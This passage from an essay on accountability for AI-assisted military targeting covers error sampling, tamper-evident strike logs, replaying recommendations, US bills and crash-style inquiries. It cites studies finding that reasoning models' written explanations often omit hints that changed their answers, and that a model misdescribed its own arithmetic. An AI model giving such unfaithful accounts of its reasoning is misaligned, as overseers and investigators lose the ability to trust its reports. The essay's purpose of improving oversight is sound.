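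If a sorting program flagged half of the 540 errors in the invented campaign and 5 per cent of the 12,960 correct strikes, it would produce 918 flags, 648 of them false alarms. People could review all 918 in about 20 person-years and, if they made no mistakes, find 270 errors. The same amount of work on strikes chosen at random would find about 37. So the program would be very useful for finding errors even though most of its flags were wrong.

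But it would be a poor way to measure the error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers banned posts on online platforms, shows that false alarms dominate the result when violations are rare. Missed errors are also a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked other AI agents' conversations and detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in them. It reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. A result of zero from such a judge gives no upper limit on the true number.

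People therefore need to check a random sample of the strikes that the software clears. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors, enough to show that the software was missing some. Adding a second AI model may not help as much as adding a person. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that, in reviews of scientific papers, criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for pairs that included a human. If the models also read the same target database, they may clear the same wrong strikes.

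### What a family could learn from a sample

In a sample of 300 strikes from 13,500, a bombed house has a one in 45 chance of selection. Families whose houses were not selected would learn nothing about their own cases. Neighbours may have strong evidence about who a dead man was, so a campaign-wide error rate of 4 per cent does not mean there is a 4 per cent chance that he was a civilian. The military also should not reject a complaint on the grounds that its strikes are usually accurate. If the evidence points to a possible war crime, investigators have to pursue it whether or not the strike was in the sample.

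Establishing what happened in one case may also not show how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq, has a letter of condolence and an admission that the US military killed him unintentionally. But nobody can count his death in an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, because the military does not know whether it used AI in the strike that killed him.

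Some families cannot get a report to the people responsible. In *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Zhang (2026) reports that Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, which directs operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The command replied that it had no infrastructure for handling such reports.

A small staff would have to divide its time between reviewing a random sample of strikes and reviewing complaints. Nine people have about 16,200 working hours a year. If they spent 12,000 on the sample, they could review 105 complaints at 40 hours each. During the campaign against Islamic State, the military assessed about that many in six weeks.

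## Proposals for reviewable records and independent investigation

Much of the 40 hours that a careful review might take would be spent finding records, such as the target folder, the video and the database entry as it stood on the day. Staff could avoid much of this work by keeping the records together from the moment someone nominates a target. They would also know afterwards whether AI had helped to choose the target.

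Companies have similar trouble with their own software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, how engineers had configured it and who had approved it, but many organisations leave such details scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The paper proposes an audit trail, a dated record that links a system's technical history to the decisions people made about it, and that nobody can alter unnoticed. A targeting record would need more, because the reviewer also has to judge one person's approval of one attack.

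### What to keep for one nomination

In this invented example, a system like Maven recommends attacking a warehouse.

| Field | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with provenance | The satellite image, database entry and intercepts, with the source, date and change history of each | What information did the recommendation rest on, and how old was it? |
| Software version and settings | Every model and program involved, with its thresholds and instructions | Can investigators run the same system again? |
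| Output and confidence | "Weapons store, 0.91", as it appeared on the screen, with any warnings | What did the staff see? |
| Alternatives shown | Other labels for the building, and other targets on the list | Did the staff have a reason for doubt, or a safer option? |
| Operator's activity | The files the officer opened, and for how long | Did anyone check the recommendation? |
| Approval | The name, time, legal advice, expected harm and conditions | Who accepted responsibility, and for what kind of attack? |
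| Later evidence | Damage reports, complaints and witness accounts, each with the date it arrived | Was the judgment correct? |

The staff have to save both the score and what it meant, since 0.91 could refer to the type of building or to what is inside it.

The platform's name isn't enough to identify the software, since one platform can contain several companies' models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. That work helped US forces aim more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Claude was reportedly in Maven too, so a reviewer could not tell from a log entry reading "Maven" which model had ranked a target or summarised its file.

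Staff should add later evidence without overwriting anything. Suppose an analyst corrects the warehouse's entry to "food store" the day after the strike, and the database keeps only the latest version. A reviewer who opens it a year later will think the commander ignored a clear warning. Someone can also edit an old entry so that a careless check looks thorough.

The same record should exist for targets that officers rejected, so that reviewers can sample those decisions too. The records would need little storage, at least for the strikes themselves. If each record took up 10 gigabytes, most of it video, the records for the 13,500 strikes in Iran would total 135 terabytes, which would fit on about five large hard drives.

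### How a tamper-evident log works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints below are invented and shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

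| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02.10: software recommends the warehouse | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02.14: officer opens the file for 20 seconds | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 02.40: commander approves the strike | b904 | 3fd2 |

If someone changes "20 seconds" to "20 minutes", the fingerprint of entry 2 will no longer be b904 and will not match the copy in entry 3. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate entry 3 and everything after it. To guard against this, the military can send the latest fingerprint every hour to someone outside the command, such as an inspector general or a court. The recipient cannot learn anything about the target from "3fd2" but can check years later whether the log still produces it, so a forger would have at most an hour to change an entry undetected.

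Giving an outsider fingerprints of the log protects only entries that someone made and kept. If a unit destroys the log, the outsider can prove that it existed but cannot recover its contents. Fingerprints also cannot show that something is missing because an officer discussed the target by telephone or in another chat program. Auditors can partly test for gaps by comparing the log with other counts, such as the air force's bomb stocks, which fall after a strike even if nobody logged it.

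Ordinary filing may matter as much as cryptography. A searchable list of files and their locations would have been enough to locate the missing Hawija video, without any cryptographic fingerprints.

### Replaying the recommendation

With a complete record, investigators can carry out a replay in four steps.

1. They install the recorded versions of the software on a separate computer, with the same settings.
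2. They load the preserved inputs, including the database as it stood at the time, and check each against its fingerprint.
3. They run the software and compare the result with the output in the log.
4. They change one input and run it again.

The last step is often the most useful. If investigators replace a two-year-old picture of the warehouse with one taken the week before the strike and the recommendation disappears, they know a newer picture would have changed what the staff saw. For Minab, they could add the analyst's unconnected 2019 note to the database and see whether Maven would have displayed it.

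Investigators cannot replay a decision if the inputs are gone. A drone that destroys its memory on impact also destroys its last camera frames, and a platform that draws on live data may never have stored what it received. The software can also become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Just Security reports that the company responded by withdrawing them for all users. Anthropic presumably kept copies, but an investigator who relied on the public service would have had nothing to test. A military that wants to replay a commercial model's decisions therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to preserve the exact version.

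Even with the right version, the output may vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a language model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. In this test, the order depended on how many other requests the machine was handling. When the company's engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Designers can make replay exact if they accept somewhat slower software.

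Otherwise investigators have to run the system many times. Suppose the warehouse appears on the target list in 30 replays out of 100. A single replay without it would not be a sign of tampering, and even ten in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). But the 30 per cent figure would be an important finding, because the staff saw one recommendation with a high score and had no way of knowing that the software would usually have left the warehouse out.

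Investigators could show the screen that the approving officer saw to 20 other trained officers, mixed in with routine cases, and record how many approve the strike. If 18 do, the training or the display probably needs fixing. If only two do, the original officer has more to explain. The result would be rough because the officers would know the strike wasn't real, but the test would still be fairer than asking a panel that already knows how many people died.

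### Explanations that a model writes for itself

Several of the American proposals would preserve a system's "logic". This is easy for a simple program because engineers can write down the rule it follows. A language model can generate an explanation of its recommendation, but the explanation may omit factors that influenced the result.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what changed its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, so the rates may be different now. Reasoning that left out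 the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation was no guarantee of honesty.

Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used two parallel routes, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit.

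The staff should still save the model's explanation, because the officer may have relied on it. The explanation is better evidence of what persuaded the officer than of what produced the recommendation. Investigators can better test what produced the recommendation by rerunning the model with altered inputs. If the model wrote that a warehouse was suspicious because of three trucks outside, investigators can remove the trucks from the picture and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the trucks were not essential, although they may have added to evidence that was already sufficient.

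Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, raised a broader objection in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that in ordinary planning many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. This is a good reason to keep planners involved, but it is less of an obstacle to reviewing a strike afterwards, because a reviewer can learn which inputs changed the recommendation without understanding everything the system did with them.

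### Would machines be better witnesses than soldiers?

Supporters of military AI can argue that it will make targeting more accountable, since software can log every step while people forget things or protect themselves. The Aegis recordings from 1988, which corrected the memories of the Vincennes's crew, are good evidence for part of this argument. An officer who approved 200 targets in a week has little chance of remembering what was on the screen for each one.

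The argument is weaker when the reviewer wants to know why someone acted. A log can show that an officer had a file open for six minutes, but not whether the officer was reading it. If commanders demand six minutes, officers will leave files open while they do something else. Witnesses can also volunteer facts that nobody had thought to log, such as a telephone warning, as at Hawija.

People may also write less once they know that investigators will read their records. An analyst with a vague doubt about a building might mention it to a colleague but hesitate to type it into a permanent record. The military could reduce this risk by treating a recorded doubt as a point in the analyst's favour, but analysts wouldn't believe this until they saw it happen.

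The most serious limit is that a log can accurately record a decision based on false information. A flawless record of the Minab strike would show staff selecting a building that their database described as part of a naval base. It could also show who last checked the entry and when, which would help locate the mistake. But a reviewer would still need a recent picture, a business listing or someone from Minab to learn that the entry was wrong.

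Better records can establish what was on the screen and when, but they don't settle who was in the building. They are also useful only if the military keeps the logs and lets someone else read them, and buying the software doesn't ensure either.

### What the rules would make the military keep

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that its systems should be "traceable". Staff should understand the technology well enough for their role, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. A developer could satisfy this principle by documenting how it built a model, without saving anything about a particular target.

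Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive mainly covers weapons, and decision-support software such as Maven is largely outside it.

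In 2026, members of Congress tried to add more detailed rules to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, and several senators introduced separate bills.

| Measure | Status | Records it requires or would require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Traceable" principle | Adopted in 2020 | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | No record of individual targets |
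| Directive 3000.09 | Last revised in 2023 | Review of autonomous weapons before use | Mostly omits decision support |
| Senate section 1647 | Committee approved it on 10 June 2026 | Target selection data and logic; a store of incident reports | Little detail on what a record must contain |
| House section 1502 | In the bill that went to the House in July | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | No record of strikes that seemed to go well |
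| House section 1524 | In the same bill | A revised directive covering auditability and traceability | The Pentagon would write the details |
| Kelly bill (S. 4682) | Introduced on 4 June and sent to committee | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Gillibrand bill | Introduced on 2 June | Logs good enough for an investigation or after-action review | No list of contents |
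| Schiff bill (S. 4697) | Introduced on 8 June and sent to committee | A responsible commander for each attack or type of attack; a store of failure reports | May not cover stand-alone software |
| UN guiding principles | Adopted in 2019; not binding | None specified | Limited to weapons |

The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after adding amendments. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to begin debate and got 50. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records no further progress there by 24 July. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of these sections can become law. The House had also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which made agreement harder.

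Senate section 1647 largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require officials to check, before anyone builds a prototype, that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment. Logging is also easiest to add at that stage, because engineers may struggle to reconstruct operators' actions if the finished system never recorded them.

House section 1524 would extend the existing directive to AI that recommends targets or helps to plan attacks. Clark called this a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general quoted in the same article, agreed that such systems need oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved. His concern applies more to limits on using AI than to record-keeping, which would remain useful however good the software became.

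Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* comes closest to the list of fields above because it names both the operator's actions and the machine's data. The records must be good enough to support a review after an attack. But that review would examine whether commanders could exercise responsibility over the system and whether the military used it in line with legal and ethical principles, so the bill doesn't require anyone to add later evidence about who died.

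Kelly's bill would also create a collection of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. Reviewers rarely see cases that didn't lead to an attack. The Minab strike might not qualify, though. If the software displayed the entry it was given and the commanders attacked the building they meant to attack, nothing malfunctioned and the software did not depart from their intent. The strike would then be included only if someone classified the staff's reliance on Maven as a failure of interaction between people and machines, or if the Defense Secretary added it under a general clause.

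Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would be stronger in one respect. It explicitly covers systems that recommend targets and would forbid the military to deploy one until a very senior official had confirmed in writing that it met the bill's requirements, including adequate logs. If the logs later proved useless, investigators would know which official to question. However, the requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", which gives that official a good deal of discretion.

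Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) applies to AI that generates, prioritises or recommends targets, but only when it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Government lawyers could argue that Maven is neither, because it gives information to people and doesn't fire anything. Adding decision-support systems to the definition would be an easy fix.

Just Security compared these bills and found that they give little guidance on which records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain a death to a family. None covers how to investigate a strike after AI has contributed to civilian harm. The criticism is fair, although laws often leave such details to regulations. Congress could specify the seven fields, set a minimum period for keeping them, and require the military to preserve everything once anyone alleges civilian harm.

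Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a separate House bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would be a useful check on software that misreads an image, but it might not have helped at Minab, where the wrong database entry was itself a non-AI source. The bill exempts missile defence systems such as Patriot.

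The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced only general language on accountability. In the principles they adopted in 2019, governments agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that such weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles do not mention logs. By late November 2026, governments had not agreed on a treaty text. Because the talks are about weapons, even a strong treaty might leave out software that only recommends targets.

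Civilian law is already more specific. Ojewale and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically. The act counts software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### An investigator modelled on air-crash inquiries

A good record is of little use if the command that ordered the strike decides who can read it. An independent investigator needs to control the report's publication as well as the inquiry, as shown by the fact that the Minab findings are unpublished.

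Air-crash investigators have this control in many countries. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, they look for causes in order to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. They are supposed to send a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publish a final one within a year. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts but does not let them write its conclusions.

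A similar body for investigating strikes would need staff with security clearances, the power to secure logs within hours, and money to find witnesses in other countries. It would also need to publish basic facts early. Under a 30-day deadline, the Pentagon would have had to confirm by the end of March 2026 whose missiles had hit the Minab school, even if investigators needed many more months to explain why.

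The comparison with aviation has limits. Airlines, manufacturers and passengers all want the aircraft to land safely. After a strike, the attacker may benefit if the facts remain unclear, and so may an armed group that wants its dead fighters to pass as civilians. Investigators may also be unable to visit the site, and would then need other ways to reach witnesses.

It is also unclear which investigator both sides would accept as independent. Iran would be unlikely to accept an American board's account of Minab, even an honest one, so the facts could remain contested. An international body would have more credibility abroad but less access, as the UN mission found when American officials did not reply to its request for a meeting. The best available arrangement may be a national body that can compel its own military to produce evidence and must share the non-secret part with a UN inquiry.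 The inquiry could then test the American evidence against what families and hospital staff had told it.

It is harder to promise witnesses confidentiality after a strike than after an air crash. Air-crash investigators get candid answers partly because they are not looking for someone to punish, but a strike may have been a war crime, which the state would have a duty to investigate. The US Air Force handles a similar conflict by holding two inquiries after a serious crash. One aims to prevent another accident and can promise witnesses confidentiality, while the other gathers evidence that the Air Force can release and use in legal proceedings. After a strike, a safety team could likewise keep soldiers' statements confidential but give prosecutors the original logs and video. Prosecutors would have to conduct their own interviews with the soldiers, with the usual legal protections.

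Airwars recorded at least 30 incidents of civilian death in the 2025 Yemen campaign. If an independent body spent 2,000 hours investigating each one, it would need 60,000 hours, or about 33 people working for a year. The United States could afford that, but in a larger war the body could not examine every complaint this thoroughly and would need a rule for choosing cases. It could investigate every strike that reportedly killed ten or more civilians or hit a school or hospital, plus a random selection of smaller strikes so that commanders could not predict which ones it would examine.

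### A pause after grave harm

A government could also require its forces to stop using a targeting system, or part of one, after it contributes to a disaster. Aviation has precedents. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people, and it stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months. The US military has done the same when its own people died, grounding its V-22 Osprey fleet for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen in November 2023.

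Switching off Maven during a war could do harm. Staff trained on it would have to return to older methods, perhaps with less information about civilians, and would still be using the same faulty database. A pause is more useful if it matches the suspected cause. After Minab, commanders could have stopped attacking fixed targets whose identifications were old until someone had looked at a new image of each, while continuing to use Maven for everything else. If such targets made up a tenth of the 300 to 500 that US forces were hitting each day, the pause would have affected 30 to 50 a day, some for only a few hours.

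The pause could begin when an independent investigator makes a quick provisional finding, based on the strike log and the first damage assessment, that a strike probably caused grave harm and that the cause might recur. If the pause depended on the military admitting responsibility, commanders would have a reason to delay the admission, and if a public allegation were enough, an enemy could stop American attacks by inventing one. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment at Minab within a week, so a decision in days is realistic when the records exist.

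### Secrecy, trade secrets and enemies who would not reciprocate

Commanders have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, since a target file may reveal an informant or show which telephones the attacker can intercept. Cleared investigators can read the file and publish their conclusions without naming the source. The Pentagon published much of its inquiry into Iran Air 655 within two months. Outsiders would have to trust the investigators about the hidden parts, but that is a smaller drawback than having to trust the command that carried out the strike.

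The tempo of a campaign is a weaker objection to keeping records than to checking targets, because software can log an officer's actions without slowing the officer down, and investigators can read the log later. A mandatory pause or a second check before an attack does take time, but the military should have to explain what it would have lost by waiting.

Contractors may object that a replay would expose their trade secrets. Gillibrand's bill would require makers of the most advanced models to send incident reports to the Pentagon, and would protect trade secrets in those reports. But the bill deals much more with security than with mistaken strikes. A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of its model and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. It would have no clear duty to report that its software had recommended striking a school based on old data,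 unless the Defense Secretary required it.

Investigators can test a company's code without publishing it. The government's contract could require the supplier to preserve each version used in combat and let cleared investigators run it on a secure computer. The supplier's engineers would probably have to help, as aircraft manufacturers do after crashes, but investigators should choose the tests themselves, because a company defending its product has an interest in which inputs they try.

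Adversaries would probably not open their own records. Russia, for example, is unlikely to hand over the launch settings of the drones that hit Kyiv. If the United States published its mistakes, enemies would to some extent use them as propaganda while admitting nothing themselves. But Iran made propaganda from Minab during months of American silence, which also made it harder for the Pentagon to rebut false figures. The duty to take precautions also applies regardless of how the enemy behaves.

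The stronger objection to disclosure is that an enemy could learn how to fool the software. If a report revealed that a painted playground wall was enough to remove a building from the target list, an armed group could paint its barracks the same way to protect them. Investigators could reasonably keep such details secret and still disclose that the building hit was a school, how old the information about it was, and who approved the strike without checking that information.
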